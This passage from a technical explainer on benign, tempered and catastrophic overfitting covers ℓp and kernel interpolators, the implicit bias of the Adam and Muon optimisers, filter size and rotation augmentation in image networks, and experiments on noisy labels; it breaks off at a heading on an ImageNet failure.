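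v · m^(2/q) · k^(max(2/p − 1, 0)) ≪ n ≪ m^(min(2/q, 1))

The left inequality prevents the weak inputs from taking over the fit to the signal. The right one ensures there are enough weak inputs to fit the noise while adding little to the norm. At p = 2, they reduce to the two Euclidean inequalities in the previous section.

A stronger preference for sparsity makes the right-hand inequality much harder to satisfy. With 1,000 examples, the number of weak inputs must be well above 1,000 at p = 2, 32,000 at p = 1.5 and a billion at p = 1.2. These conditions are sufficient, but they are known to be necessary only at p = 2, so at the smaller values of p a model with fewer weak inputs might still overfit benignly.

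At p = 1, however, the same paper gives an example in which benign overfitting fails. The true signal is zero. The first input takes the values 1 and −1, and the other, weaker inputs take the values s and −s for some s below 1. There are more than 2n·2ⁿ inputs, so every possible pattern of signs across the n examples almost certainly appears among the weaker ones. The smallest ℓ1 norm of weights that fit a set of residuals then depends only on the largest residual in absolute value, whereas for Gaussian inputs it depends on the Euclidean length of the residual vector.

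The learner therefore chooses the first coefficient to make the largest residual as small as possible. Multiplying each example's noise by its first input gives n numbers, and the chosen coefficient lies halfway between the largest and the smallest of them. Least squares would take their average. A single outlier barely affects an average of many numbers, but it shifts the midpoint by half its distance from the others. In the construction, each example has a 1/n chance of noise that is 1 + √(log n) times the usual size. With probability at least 1/5, the excess risk is at least

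σ² · log(n) / 9

so this lower bound grows without limit as data accumulate. For Gaussian inputs with the same variances, the results of Koehler and colleagues imply benign overfitting.

This counterexample rules out a general guarantee for p = 1, but it isn't a realistic data set because even with only 100 examples it needs more than 10³² inputs. Wang and colleagues simulated 400 examples with far fewer inputs than that, each either 1 or −1, and the error followed the Gaussian formula.

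In October 2026, Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓq-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem*, relaxed the assumptions further. For p between 1 and 2, their theorem needs only finitely many moments of the inputs and noise, and it allows weak inputs with unequal variances v₁, v₂ and so on. The noise cost is of order σ²n/R, with

R = (v₁^(q/2) + v₂^(q/2) + …)² / (v₁^q + v₂^q + …)

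At q = 2, this is the effective rank Rₖ from the Euclidean theorem.

Their theorem applies when n is below roughly m^(2/q), while Donhauser and colleagues assume that n is above d^(2/q). The two cases differ because, when n is below d^(2/q) and all inputs have equal variance, imitating the relevant input takes a smaller norm than using it, so the learner loses even a one-sparse signal. It can keep the signal only if the relevant inputs have much more variance than the rest, just as with the Euclidean norm. The variances of the weak inputs must also decay more slowly when p is lower. If they fall as j^(−α), the conditions allow α up to 1 at p = 2 but only up to 1/3 at p = 1.2.

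### The norms behind Adam and Muon

Engineers don't usually choose a norm when they train a neural network, but their training algorithm may favour one. In *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied this link in linear models and pointed out that changing the algorithm, or even one of its settings, can change which exact fit it reaches. In linear regression, gradient descent is known to lead to the minimum-ℓ2-norm solution, and mirror descent, which takes its gradient steps in transformed coordinates, can reach the minimum-ℓp-norm solution for any finite p above 1.

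The optimisers Adam and Muon are both used to train large language models. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, so all the weights tend to move by similar amounts. This roughly matches steepest descent under the ℓ∞ norm, the largest absolute coefficient. Muon adjusts whole weight matrices and makes all the singular values of each update equal. The corresponding norm is the spectral norm, a matrix's largest singular value.

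Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved a version of this link for classification. With the usual classification losses, the weights keep growing after the network has fitted every label, so the theorem concerns their direction. If the direction converges, the limit satisfies the local optimality conditions for maximizing the margin. The margin is the network's lowest score for a correct label after rescaling the weights to norm 1. This norm is the ℓ∞ norm for Adam and the largest spectral norm among the weight matrices for Muon.

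The proof covers two-class problems and smooth networks trained with infinitely small steps and a decaying learning rate, and it omits the small constant that keeps Adam from dividing by zero. It does not cover regression with squared loss or the training of language models. A solution can also satisfy the local conditions without having the largest possible margin.

Other results suggest that the norm depends on more than the choice of optimiser. According to *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025), Adam can converge to the ℓ2 margin when it processes one example at a time. *Watch Your Step* (2026) reports that Adam's preferred margin also depends on the learning-rate schedule. The model matters as well. In *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025), Adam recovered a sparse truth with 10,000 inputs from about 420 examples, while the error of stochastic gradient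 descent fell more gradually. That experiment used a diagonal network, a linear model in which each coefficient is a product of weights. According to the paper, Adam's bias can make predictions worse in other models.

The ℓ1 results therefore do not apply directly to Adam. In a plain linear model, the ℓ∞ norm is at the opposite extreme from ℓ1, because it depends only on the largest coefficient and so does not penalise spreading the fit across many coefficients. It is still a conjecture that these norms explain how large networks store noise. The most direct evidence comes from *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026), which compared optimisers in the fine-tuning of language models. Muon memorised more of the corrupted data than AdamW (a variant of Adam) or stochastic gradient descent did, and began to do so earlier, but it memorised less of the clean data. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* suggests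 that Muon's updates make rote memorisation easier because they change a weight matrix in all directions at once, but it presents this as a hypothesis, and the linear theorems do not establish it.

An interpolator with only a weak preference for sparsity can still lose most of the signal, as the ℓ∞ norm also shows. The Euclidean example in the previous section had 1,000 examples, ten strong inputs and 100,000 weak inputs with variance 0.0001. Suppose that one strong input has a true coefficient of 1, the other coefficients are zero, and the noise variance is 1. The minimum-ℓ2-norm interpolator recovers about 99 per cent of the true coefficient. The minimum-ℓ∞-norm interpolator makes the largest coefficient as small as possible. The weak inputs can fit the noise and nearly all of the signal with coefficients of only about 0.05, so the estimate for the strong input also falls to about 0.05.

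The resulting excess risk is about 0.92. Only 0.03 comes from the coefficients on the weak inputs, and the remaining 0.89 comes from signal that the fit fails to recover. A weak bias can therefore limit the harm from noise without making the predictions accurate. Accuracy also requires a norm that suits the true coefficients. *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression* (2025) derives the best convex choice and finds that, with isotropic inputs, it is the Euclidean norm when the true coefficients are Gaussian and so spread over all the inputs. For the one-sparse truth above, minimizing the same norm lost 98 per cent of the signal.

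## How filter size and rotation invariance change the cost of noise

Image models usually have strong inductive biases other than a preference for few non-zero coefficients. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, so it favours functions that combine neighbouring pixels. Training on rotated copies of each image pushes a network towards ignoring orientation. Aerni and colleagues studied both preferences, proving a result for a convolutional kernel and running experiments on small neural networks. In both the proof and the experiments, a stronger preference made interpolating noisy labels more harmful, as Donhauser and colleagues had found for sparse linear models.

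### A kernel that looks through a window

In the theorem, each input is a list of d numbers, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, so the inputs are random corners of a d-dimensional hypercube. In the simplest case, the label is the product of the first two numbers, x₁x₂, plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². This product is uncorrelated with each of the d numbers, so a linear function of them cannot predict it, and the learner has to find out that this pair matters.

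Kernel regression predicts from similarity scores between a new input and each training input. Here the score compares two inputs through a window of q consecutive positions and averages over the d places where the window can start, wrapping round at the end of the list:

K(x, x′) = (1/d) Σₖ κ(⟨x in window k, x′ in window k⟩ / q)

Here κ is a nonlinear function, such as the exponential, and q is the filter size. Every function this kernel can produce is a sum of functions that each depend on one window. The sum can contain the product x₁x₂, but not a product of inputs too far apart to fit in one window. A small filter therefore gives the kernel a strong inductive bias towards local functions, such as the target x₁x₂.

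All the quantities grow or shrink with d, up to constant factors:

- the sample size is n = d^ℓ
- the filter size is q = d^β, with β between 0 and 1
- the noise variance is σ² = d^(−s)
- the ridge penalty is λ = d^r, where r = 0 also covers the minimum-norm interpolator

If the target is a product of L neighbouring inputs, the theorem gives these rates with high probability:

squared statistical bias = n^(−2 + (2/ℓ)(1 + r + β(L − 1)))

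variance = n^(−(s + r)/ℓ − (β/ℓ)·min(δ, 1 − δ))

Here δ is the fractional part of (ℓ − r − 1)/β. The upper and lower bounds match up to constants. Aerni and colleagues illustrate the case ℓ = 2, s = 0.6 and L = 2, where the sample size grows as d² and the noise variance shrinks as n^(−0.3).

### Where the two rates come from

The kernel's features are products of inputs that fit inside one window. Ignoring constants, there are d·q products of two inputs, d·q² of three and d·q^(j−1) of j. The total variance is about the same for each product size, so a single product of j inputs has a variance of about 1/(d·q^(j−1)). Kernel regression is linear regression on these features, and the effective-rank analysis from the Euclidean case applies. The interpolator learns the coefficients for product sizes with fewer than n products. It fits the noise with the longer products, which number more than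 n and together act as a built-in penalty of constant size.

The built-in penalty removes a fraction of about dq/n from the coefficient on x₁x₂. Squaring this gives

squared statistical bias ≈ (dq/n)² = n^(β − 1)

A smaller filter leaves fewer pairs among which the learner must find the right one, so it lowers the statistical bias.

The variance has the same form as in the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues, σ²(k/n + n/R), where k is the number of products the model learns and R is the number of products of the next size up. At β = 0.8, there are d^1.8 pairs and d^2.6 triples, and the sample size n = d² lies between them. Estimating the pairs adds k/n = d^(−0.2) to the sum, and storing noise in the triples adds n/R = d^(−0.6). The larger term, d^(−0.2), equals n^(−0.1), and multiplying it by the noise variance gives n^(−0.4).

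At β = 0.3, the products of two, three, four and five inputs number d^1.3, d^1.6, d^1.9 and d^2.2. The model now learns every product of up to four inputs, although only one pair carries any signal. The estimation term k/n is d^(−0.1), or n^(−0.05), which makes the variance n^(−0.35).

Each additional input multiplies the number of products by q. Both terms are small when the sample size n is far above one of these numbers and far below the next, which is possible only if q is large. At best, n lies midway between them on a logarithmic scale and both terms are about 1/√q, so the variance cannot fall below roughly σ²/√q. This is why noise does more harm when the window is narrow.

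The variance rises unevenly as the filter shrinks, peaking whenever n matches the number of products of some size, as at β = 0.5, where there are about d² triples. Between peaks it falls, but less far each time. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) describes a similar pattern for kernel regression in high dimensions as the sample grows. Each time n passes another power of d, the regression learns polynomials of one more degree, and the error can peak at that point.

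### Harmless interpolation can be less accurate

For β between 1/2 and 2/3, the variance exponent simplifies to 0.2 − β. Setting it equal to the bias exponent β − 1 gives a threshold of β = 0.6. The table shows the rates at the threshold and on either side of it, ignoring constants.

| β | Squared statistical bias | Variance | Interpolator's excess risk | Best ridge's excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
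| 0.3 | n^(−0.7) | n^(−0.35) | n^(−0.35) | n^(−0.475) |
| 0.6 | n^(−0.4) | n^(−0.4) | n^(−0.4) | n^(−0.4) |
| 0.8 | n^(−0.2) | n^(−0.4) | n^(−0.2) | n^(−0.2) |

Interpolation is harmless at β = 0.8, because most of the error is statistical bias and a ridge penalty that grew with d would only increase it. At β = 0.3, most of the error is variance, and a penalty of about d^0.225 reduces it. The penalty shrinks the coefficients on products of four inputs towards zero, but shrinks the coefficient on x₁x₂ much less because each pair has much larger variance. The squared statistical bias rises and the variance falls until both are n^(−0.475).

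Yet interpolation predicts better with the narrow filter (β = 0.3), where it is harmful, than with the wide one (β = 0.8), where it is harmless. With 100 million examples and every constant set to 1, the wide filter's excess risk would be 0.025, with or without a ridge penalty. The narrow filter's would be 0.0016 with interpolation and 0.00016 with the best ridge penalty. Widening the filter to make interpolation harmless would therefore raise the interpolator's error about sixteenfold. The wide filter's error would be about six times the noise variance, so most of it would come from missing signal.

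The threshold also depends on how noisy the labels are. Repeating the calculation with a noise exponent of 0.4, which means noisier labels, moves it to β = 0.65, and an exponent of 0.8 moves it to 0.55. So interpolating with the same filter can be harmless on one data set but harmful on a noisier one.

Whether a perfect fit is harmless also depends on what it is compared with. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) analyses a linear model with no label noise. All the training inputs have the same value in one signal direction, and their remaining components are perpendicular to one another. Every training label is 1. With 500 examples, a signal variance of 100 and 50,000 nuisance directions of variance 1, the minimum-norm interpolator has a test error of 0.25, compared with 1 for always predicting zero.

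The interpolator underestimates the signal coefficient by half. A ridge penalty or early stopping would shrink that coefficient further, so interpolation is harmless by the usual definition. But nearly doubling all the interpolator's coefficients cuts the test error to about 0.01, according to Ranade and Sahai's formulas. The rescaled predictor outputs about 1.98 on every training example, so it fits the training data poorly. The best predictor of this kind needs only about 15 examples to match the error that the interpolator reaches with 500.

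### Why the best wide-filter model fits some noise

A second theorem shows that, below the threshold, the best ridge model's training error approaches σ², the error of a model that predicts x₁x₂ exactly and ignores the noise. Above the threshold, the training error stays below cσ² for some constant c less than 1, so the best model must fit part of the noise.

The built-in penalty explains the difference. With an explicit penalty λ and a built-in penalty b, the model leaves roughly λ/(λ + b) of each example's noise unfitted. For a narrow filter, the best λ grows with d while b stays constant, so nearly all the noise remains unfitted. For a wide filter, the best λ stays bounded because a growing λ would increase the statistical bias, which already dominates. If that λ equaled b, the model would fit half of each example's noise, and its training error would be σ²/4.

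A wide-filter model needs a small penalty to keep its estimate of x₁x₂, and with a small penalty it also fits noise, though the noise itself doesn't help. Raising the penalty until the training error matched a known noise level would therefore regularise this model too heavily.

Interpolation can count as harmless and still do worse than the best regularised model. Two errors have the same rate if their ratio stays bounded, so the rates would match even if a ridge model had half the interpolator's error at every sample size. The theorem therefore does not imply that the best penalty is zero.

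### How large the problem has to be

The rates describe very large problems. With d = 100, n = 10,000 and β = 0.3, the window covers only four inputs. The kernel's functions are then combinations of 801 products, including the constant, which is too few to fit 10,000 noisy labels. If all the constants are 1, a kernel with this β cannot interpolate until d reaches about 6,000 and the sample exceeds 30 million. Even with 100 million examples, the kernel would have only about three products per example, so the risks of 0.025 and 0.0016 are illustrations of the exponents, not forecasts.

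The bound on the probability that the rates fail also shrinks slowly. At β = 0.3, it falls as d^(−0.1), so halving it requires about a thousand times as many inputs.

The proof relies on hypercontractivity, a property that limits how often polynomials of the inputs take extreme values. Mathematicians have established it for only a few high-dimensional distributions, including the hypercube and the sphere, and Aerni and colleagues expect that going beyond it will require new tools in random matrix theory. They also note that such kernels generally can't be expected to interpolate harmlessly when the inputs have few dimensions. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all work on benign overfitting in neural networks assumes far more dimensions than examples, although a fixed dimension is often more realistic.

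### Circles and crosses

Aerni and colleagues tested whether the same pattern appears in neural networks, which learn their own features. They generated black images of 32 × 32 pixels, each containing ten shapes, all circles in one class and all crosses in the other. No shape was larger than 5 × 5 pixels, so a 5 × 5 filter can cover a whole shape, and larger filters add no information that helps to tell the classes apart.

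Each network had a single convolutional layer with 128 filters. The next step kept only each filter's strongest response across the image, and two ordinary layers turned these responses into a prediction. The filter size limits how large a patch of the image can influence a single response. If the filter covers the whole image, the model becomes a fully connected network.

The networks trained on 200 images, with correct labels in some runs and 40 flipped labels in others, and all reached zero training error. The test set had 100,000 correctly labelled images, and the results are averages over five data sets with 15 training runs each. Early stopping replaced the ridge penalty, and the stopping point was the one with the lowest test error.

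With clean labels, the 5 × 5 filter gave the lowest test error, and interpolation did no harm at any filter size. With noisy labels, early stopping made no difference for large filters, but as the filters shrank, it began to give a lower test error than interpolation. At the best stopping point, networks with small filters predicted the true class for all 40 mislabelled training images, while networks with large filters had already fitted every wrong label.

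The reason is probably similar to the one for the kernel. A large filter can detect the arrangement of ten shapes in a mislabelled image, and that arrangement almost never recurs. A network with 5 × 5 filters can distinguish a mislabelled image only by small patches, and similar patches appear in many other images. Correctly labelled images therefore share the features that the network uses to fit the wrong label.

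Double descent offers a rival explanation. Smaller filters have fewer parameters, so they bring the network closer to the interpolation threshold, where regularisation helps most. To test this, Aerni and colleagues widened the convolutional layer by factors of up to 16. If the number of parameters were responsible, the gap should have closed, but it remained large for the 5 × 5 filter:

| Filters in the layer | Parameters | Test error, stopped early | Test error, interpolating |
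|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 289,281 | 0.0062% | 3.63% |
| 2,048 | 578,049 | 0.0049% | 3.37% |

Both networks have more than a thousand parameters per training image, yet fitting the flipped labels raised the test error several hundredfold. Another comparison separates filter size from model size more directly. A network with 512 filters of size 5 × 5 (about 145,000 parameters) benefits greatly from early stopping, while a smaller network with 128 filters of size 27 × 27 (about 127,000 parameters) does not. The number of parameters therefore cannot explain the pattern, although the interpolation error falls slightly with width.

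### Satellite images at several angles

The other experiment used EuroSAT, a collection of real satellite images in ten classes of land use. A rotated image of a forest still shows a forest, so a preference for ignoring orientation suits the task. Aerni and colleagues took 7,680 training images and, in the noisy runs, gave 20 per cent of them a wrong class chosen at random. They then replaced each image with between 1 and 12 copies rotated to evenly spaced angles. All copies of an image had the same label, whether right or wrong.

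The model was a Wide Residual Network, a standard image network, with 16 layers and about 6 million parameters. Every run used 144,000 weight updates, so the network trained on some version of each original image the same number of times, regardless of the number of rotations. The results are averages over five random initialisations on one data set, so this experiment was repeated less thoroughly than the one with circles and crosses.

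More rotations lowered the test error when the labels were clean, but widened the gap between the interpolating network and the one stopped early when the labels were noisy. Adding a single copy of each image, turned by 180 degrees, was enough to make interpolation harmful. The network stopped at the best moment had fitted more than half of the wrong labels when trained on one orientation per image, but almost none when trained on 12 rotations.

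This trend also held in a network twice as wide, with about 24 million parameters. But adding rotations changes both the preference for rotation invariance and the training data. Twelve rotations turn 7,680 training images into 92,160 and repeat each wrong label twelve times, at every orientation in which a similar test image might appear. This repetition could cause part of the harm, and the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the preference.

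Training on rotated copies also differs from using an architecture that is invariant by construction. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) found that, except in the smallest cases, training-time augmentation alone never reached the accuracy target. When predictions were also averaged over all transformed versions of each test input, augmentation matched the built-in symmetry exactly. The EuroSAT predictions were not averaged this way, so the results may not carry over to networks with the symmetry built in.

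Theory does not yet settle how augmentation interacts with label noise. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise*, derive conditions under which augmentation helps or hurts. They argue that it makes learning less certain because it loosens their error bounds, but a looser upper bound does not show that the actual error is higher. They analyse only augmentation done during training and exclude copies made beforehand, like those in the EuroSAT experiment, because such copies are not independent examples.

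### What tasks built to match the model can show

Aerni and colleagues deliberately chose tasks whose true structure matched the networks' preference, so a mismatch between preference and task cannot explain why the strongly biased networks do worse. The experiments therefore also show strong biases at their best on clean data. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that a preference for a certain kind of function improves predictions only under a substantive assumption about the domain. In these tasks the assumption is true by construction or very plausible, but an engineer with a new data set usually does not know whether it holds.

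A strong inductive bias that does not suit the task can make interpolation look harmless. If the label were the product of two inputs half the length of the list apart, a kernel with a narrow filter could not represent it. Both the interpolator and the best ridge model would then fail to fit the signal, and regularisation would help little. The threshold therefore applies to biases that suit the task, and a small gap between an early-stopped and a fully trained network does not by itself show that the network has a weak inductive bias.

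The size of the gap is also specific to these experiments. The circles and crosses are so easy to distinguish that an early-stopped network makes almost no mistakes, which leaves an unusual amount of room for noise to increase the error. Because the test error determined the stopping point, the early-stopped results are also the best that early stopping could achieve. In practice, an engineer would have to choose the stopping point using a validation set that probably contains wrong labels too.

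No direct replication of either experiment seems to have appeared by late 2026. The closest recent work is *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026), which trained five kinds of image network, including two plain convolutional networks and a Wide Residual Network, without weight decay or dropout. After the networks had memorised all the wrong labels, their test error levelled off near its lowest value during training, and early stopping had little visible advantage.

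Aerni and colleagues would expect this result for ordinary networks, which they regard as weakly biased. But the networks trained with augmentation, and on EuroSAT a single extra rotation was enough to make interpolation harmful. The results may differ because of which images had noisy labels. At least some of the new experiments put random labels on automobile photographs and measured test error on cats and dogs. A network can memorise labels for automobiles without changing much of what it has learned about cats and dogs. In the EuroSAT experiment, the wrong labels were on the same kinds of image as the test set, so fitting them was more likely to affect other predictions.

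## When fitting noise leaves a lasting error

Many of the results so far let the number of input dimensions grow with the data. When someone collects more readings from the same instruments, that number stays fixed. Eventually there are more examples than a linear model with a fixed number of coefficients can fit exactly. Many kernel methods, and networks that grow with the data, can keep interpolating. For several common learners of this kind, the noise distorts predictions at every sample size.

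### Benign, tempered and catastrophic

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, sort learning methods by what happens to their expected error as examples from one fixed source accumulate:

| Regime | Regression | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Excess risk falls to zero | Excess risk falls to zero |
| Tempered | Excess risk settles at a finite value above zero | Error settles between the best possible and chance |
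| Catastrophic | Error grows without limit | Error reaches chance level |

The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, shows tempered overfitting. With enough data, the closest example is almost identical to the new input, so the only error left is the noise in the copied label, and the excess risk settles at the noise variance σ². When the inputs lie on a line, joining neighbouring readings with straight segments does somewhat better. At a fraction t of the way between two readings with noise ε₁ and ε₂, the prediction contains the noise (1 − t)ε₁ + tε₂. Its variance is ((1 − t)² + t²)σ², which averages 2σ²/3 over all positions. A single polynomial through all the readings, like the one fitted to the spring, overfits catastrophically as readings accumulate.

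All these methods have zero training error, so that measure cannot distinguish them. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) illustrates this with five learners and 4,096 examples. The label depends on one of 17 features, and random flips corrupt 10 or 20 per cent of the labels, depending on the value of that feature. Each learner fitted about 99.9 per cent of the noisy labels. Nikolaou calculates that every interpolator of these data stores the same amount of label noise, about 2,400 bits. Yet the excess error was 0.5 percentage points for a random forest, 6.4 for gradient boosting and 13.1 for a single full-depth decision tree. These figures come from one sample size, so they do not show which regime each learner belongs to.

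Mallinar and colleagues identify a method's regime from its noise profile, a graph of the limiting test error against the amount of noise added to the training labels. The profile stays at the lowest possible error for a benign method and rises with the noise for a tempered one. Because measuring the limiting error directly would take infinitely many training examples, they estimate it from a series of growing training sets.

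### How the eigenvalues decide the regime

Kernel regression can produce all three regimes. Let vᵢ be the variance of the data along the i-th direction of its derived features (the i-th eigenvalue) and sᵢ the signal variance in that direction. In the approximate formula that Mallinar and colleagues use, the interpolator recovers a share Lᵢ of the true coefficient in each direction:

Lᵢ = vᵢ / (vᵢ + κ)

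The constant κ takes the value that makes the shares add up to n, the number of examples. The test error is then

test error ≈ A·(M + σ²), with M = Σ(1 − Lᵢ)²sᵢ and A = n / (n − ΣLᵢ²)

M is the signal that the model misses, and A is the factor by which fitting the training data exactly inflates the error. The test error includes the noise in fresh labels, σ², and subtracting it gives an excess risk of AM + (A − 1)σ².

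The size of A depends on how sharply the shares drop from 1 to 0. If n directions had a share of 1 and the rest had none, ΣLᵢ² would equal n and A would be infinite, as at the interpolation threshold. If a very large number of directions have tiny shares, the squares of those shares are negligible and A is close to 1. In the earlier example with ten strong and 100,000 weak directions, A is 1.02, which matches the 0.02σ² of error added by noise.

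Suppose now that the eigenvalues follow a power law, vᵢ = i^(−a) with a above 1. Replacing the sums by integrals gives

ΣLᵢ ≈ ∫ dx/(1 + κxᵃ) and ΣLᵢ² ≈ ∫ dx/(1 + κxᵃ)²

Integrating the left-hand integral by parts shows that the right-hand integral equals 1 − 1/a times the left-hand one. Since ΣLᵢ equals n, the denominator of A is n − n(1 − 1/a) = n/a, so A = a. More data moves the drop from 1 to 0 further down the list of directions, but the drop widens in proportion. The missing signal M falls to zero, leaving a test error of aσ² and an excess risk of (a − 1)σ².

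Mallinar and colleagues prove the following limits for their formula:

| Eigenvalues | Limiting test error | Regime |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(i·lnᵇ i) with b > 1 | σ² | Benign |
| i^(−a) with a > 1 | aσ² | Tempered |
| i^(−ln i), or faster decay | Infinite | Catastrophic |

The benign case occurs with the same fragile kind of slow decay seen in linear regression, and they know of no standard kernel that has it in a fixed dimension. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) connects the three regimes to the effective rank rₖ. Overfitting is catastrophic exactly when k/rₖ grows without limit, and in some settings it is benign when k/rₖ goes to zero. For a power law, the ratio approaches a − 1, which also multiplies σ² in the excess risk.

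Kernel regression with a fixed positive ridge penalty is benign for any target that the kernel can represent. Without the penalty, a power-law kernel interpolates the noisy data and, given enough of it, has a lasting error that the regularised version avoids.

### The Laplace kernel in three and ten dimensions

The Laplace kernel measures the similarity of two inputs as exp(−distance/width). If the inputs fill a d-dimensional region or surface, its eigenvalues fall as i^(−(d+1)/d), so the exponent a is 1 + 1/d and the predicted excess risk is σ²/d.

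| | d = 3 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent a | 1.33 | 1.10 |
| Limiting test error | 1.33σ² | 1.10σ² |
| Limiting excess risk | 0.33σ² | 0.10σ² |

Suppose an engineer uses thermometers at many positions in a large hall to predict the temperature anywhere in it. Each reading has a random error of about 2 °C, or a variance of 4. Position has three coordinates, so the interpolator's excess risk settles at 4/3, or about 1.33, which is a typical error of 1.2 °C. Adding more thermometers would not reduce it. With ten input coordinates and the same noise, the typical error would be 0.6 °C. The relevant d is the dimension of the surface on which the inputs lie, which can be much lower than the number of measurements recorded for each input.

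The Gaussian kernel, exp(−distance²/width²), produces much smoother functions. Its eigenvalues fall roughly as exp(−i^(2/d)), faster than any power law, so the theory predicts catastrophic overfitting. Very wide networks whose weights barely change during training have a kernel called the neural tangent kernel. For networks with the common ReLU activation and inputs on a sphere, its eigenvalues decay like those of the Laplace kernel, which suggests tempered overfitting. Other activation functions can give a kernel that overfits catastrophically.

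### Where the theory is approximate

The limits follow rigorously from the error formula, but the formula comes from approximation methods used in physics. The main approximation treats the derived features as independent Gaussian variables. In a real kernel, the features are functions of the same input, so they depend on one another. For example, the value of cos x fixes the value of cos 2x.

Mallinar and colleagues checked the prediction on simulated Gaussian features, and with 1,024 examples the test error was already close to aσ². For the actual Laplace kernel on spheres, the excess risk fell roughly as 1/d, but the simulation could not show whether the limit was exactly σ²/d or a smaller multiple of it. In one dimension, the formula predicts an excess risk of σ², but with dense data the Laplace interpolator approaches straight segments between neighbouring readings, which leave only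 2σ²/3. The values for three and ten dimensions are therefore best read as estimates.

In *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum*, Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues (2024) gave a rigorous proof under a weaker assumption than Gaussian features. If the features are independent and sub-Gaussian, the excess risk stays between two positive constants when the eigenvalues follow a power law, and grows at least in proportion to n when they decay exponentially.

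Whether the features are independent matters. When Cheng and colleagues simulated the neural tangent kernel of a network with one hidden layer, using inputs on a disk, overfitting was catastrophic even though the eigenvalues follow a power law. The Laplace kernel stayed tempered on the same kind of data. They conclude that the link between power laws and tempered overfitting "might be too optimistic". Barzilai and Shamir (2023), in *Generalization in Kernel Regression Under Realistic Assumptions*, allow dependent features and obtain what they call nearly tempered overfitting, with a bound that comes close to a constant when the dimension is high. The eigenvalues therefore help predict the regime but do not determine it for every kernel.

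### Why smooth interpolators cannot hide the noise

*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (February 2026) proves, without the Gaussian approximation, that a broad class of smooth interpolators cannot overfit benignly. It measures smoothness with a Sobolev norm, which adds up the sizes of a function and its derivatives up to some order k. In three dimensions with k = 2, this is essentially the norm that interpolation with the Laplace kernel minimises.

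The spiked line from the spring example overfits benignly because its spikes can be as narrow as necessary. But narrowing a spike increases its Sobolev norm. A spike of height 1 and width w has second derivatives of about 1/w² over a volume of about w³. Its squared norm is therefore about (1/w²)²·w³ = 1/w, so halving the width doubles the squared norm.

If n training points fill a unit cube, neighbours are about n^(−1/3) apart. Spikes of that width are enough to fit every label, so the function with the smallest norm doesn't use much narrower ones. Each spike then occupies a volume of about 1/n, and the n spikes together take up a fixed share of the cube, however large n is. With more data, a new input is therefore as likely as before to land near a wrong label.

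The theorem makes this argument precise for inputs of fixed dimension d, under mild conditions on the data and the noise. It covers every interpolator whose norm is at most γ times the smallest possible. In three dimensions, the excess risk exceeds C·γ^(−6) with high probability once n is large enough, where C is an unspecified constant. Doubling γ makes this bound 64 times smaller, so it weakens quickly as less smooth fits are allowed. Because it is only a lower bound, it doesn't show whether overfitting is tempered or catastrophic. With squared derivatives, k must lie between d/2 and 3d/4, which excludes very smooth functions such as those of the Gaussian kernel.

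Some learners can interpolate benignly even in a fixed dimension. Mallinar and colleagues describe a kernel that adds a constant to the similarity score only when the two inputs are identical. A learner using this kernel reproduces every training label but predicts exactly what ridge regression would at new inputs. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* also cites a 2023 result by Haas and colleagues in which a suitable kernel width makes interpolation benign. Interpolation is benign in these cases because the learners can fit a wrong label without changing the function around it.

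A lasting error can also come from the loss function. Shamir points out that an exact fit minimises many training losses at once, although those losses can have different best predictors. Suppose that 90 per cent of labels are correct and the rest are too high by 10. The best prediction under squared loss is the mean, which is 1 above the truth, while the best under absolute loss is the median, which equals the truth. An interpolator that converges to the mean is benign under squared loss, but its expected absolute error approaches 1.8 as the training data grows, when the best possible is 1.

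### Networks trained to the end and networks stopped early

In 2022, Mallinar and colleagues measured noise profiles for image networks. They reduced CIFAR-10 to two classes, animals and vehicles, flipped a random fraction of the training labels, and trained a 28-layer Wide Residual Network until it fitted every label. The error on correctly labelled test images rose with the fraction of flipped labels. As the training set grew, the curves of error against label noise settled on a rising profile instead of falling to zero. The ten-class version behaved the same way.

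On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, they trained the same kind of network to tell zeros from ones. Networks trained to fit the data perfectly kept a test error that rose almost linearly with the label noise. With early stopping, the test error approached zero as the training set grew, even at considerable noise levels. They chose the stopping point by cross-validation, without using the test set. A smaller network trained to tell even from odd MNIST digits showed the same contrast between one pass through the data and training to a perfect fit.

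In these classification tasks, the profiles of interpolating networks approached lines with a slope of about one, so each additional percentage point of flipped labels added about one point of test error, much as it would for the nearest-neighbour rule. The kernel theory gives a gentler slope for regression, about 1/d for the Laplace kernel. Mallinar and colleagues regard the steeper slope in classification as unexplained.

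The most telling experiment used a task with almost nothing to learn. The inputs lay on a nine-dimensional sphere and the correct label was always 1, but a fraction of the labels were flipped to −1. Even with training sets of up to 360,000 examples, a three-layer interpolating network did not learn to answer 1 everywhere, and the difficulty of the task cannot explain this error.

A regression experiment showed when the damage occurs. The target was again a constant, with noise of variance 1. Early in training, the test error came close to the best possible. Once the training error fell below the noise variance, the network could reduce the training error further only by fitting noise, and the test error rose from then on.

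The data sets were of moderate size, the noise was purely random, and the networks were generally trained without weight decay or dropout so that they would fit the training data exactly. A finite experiment can also be too small to show the limiting behavior. The Gaussian kernel's overfitting did not look catastrophic on MNIST's 60,000 images, and its error showed no sign of diverging on a 1,000-dimensional sphere, even with a million examples. For high-dimensional inputs, the limiting behavior may appear only with more data than anyone will collect.

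### The ImageNet failure

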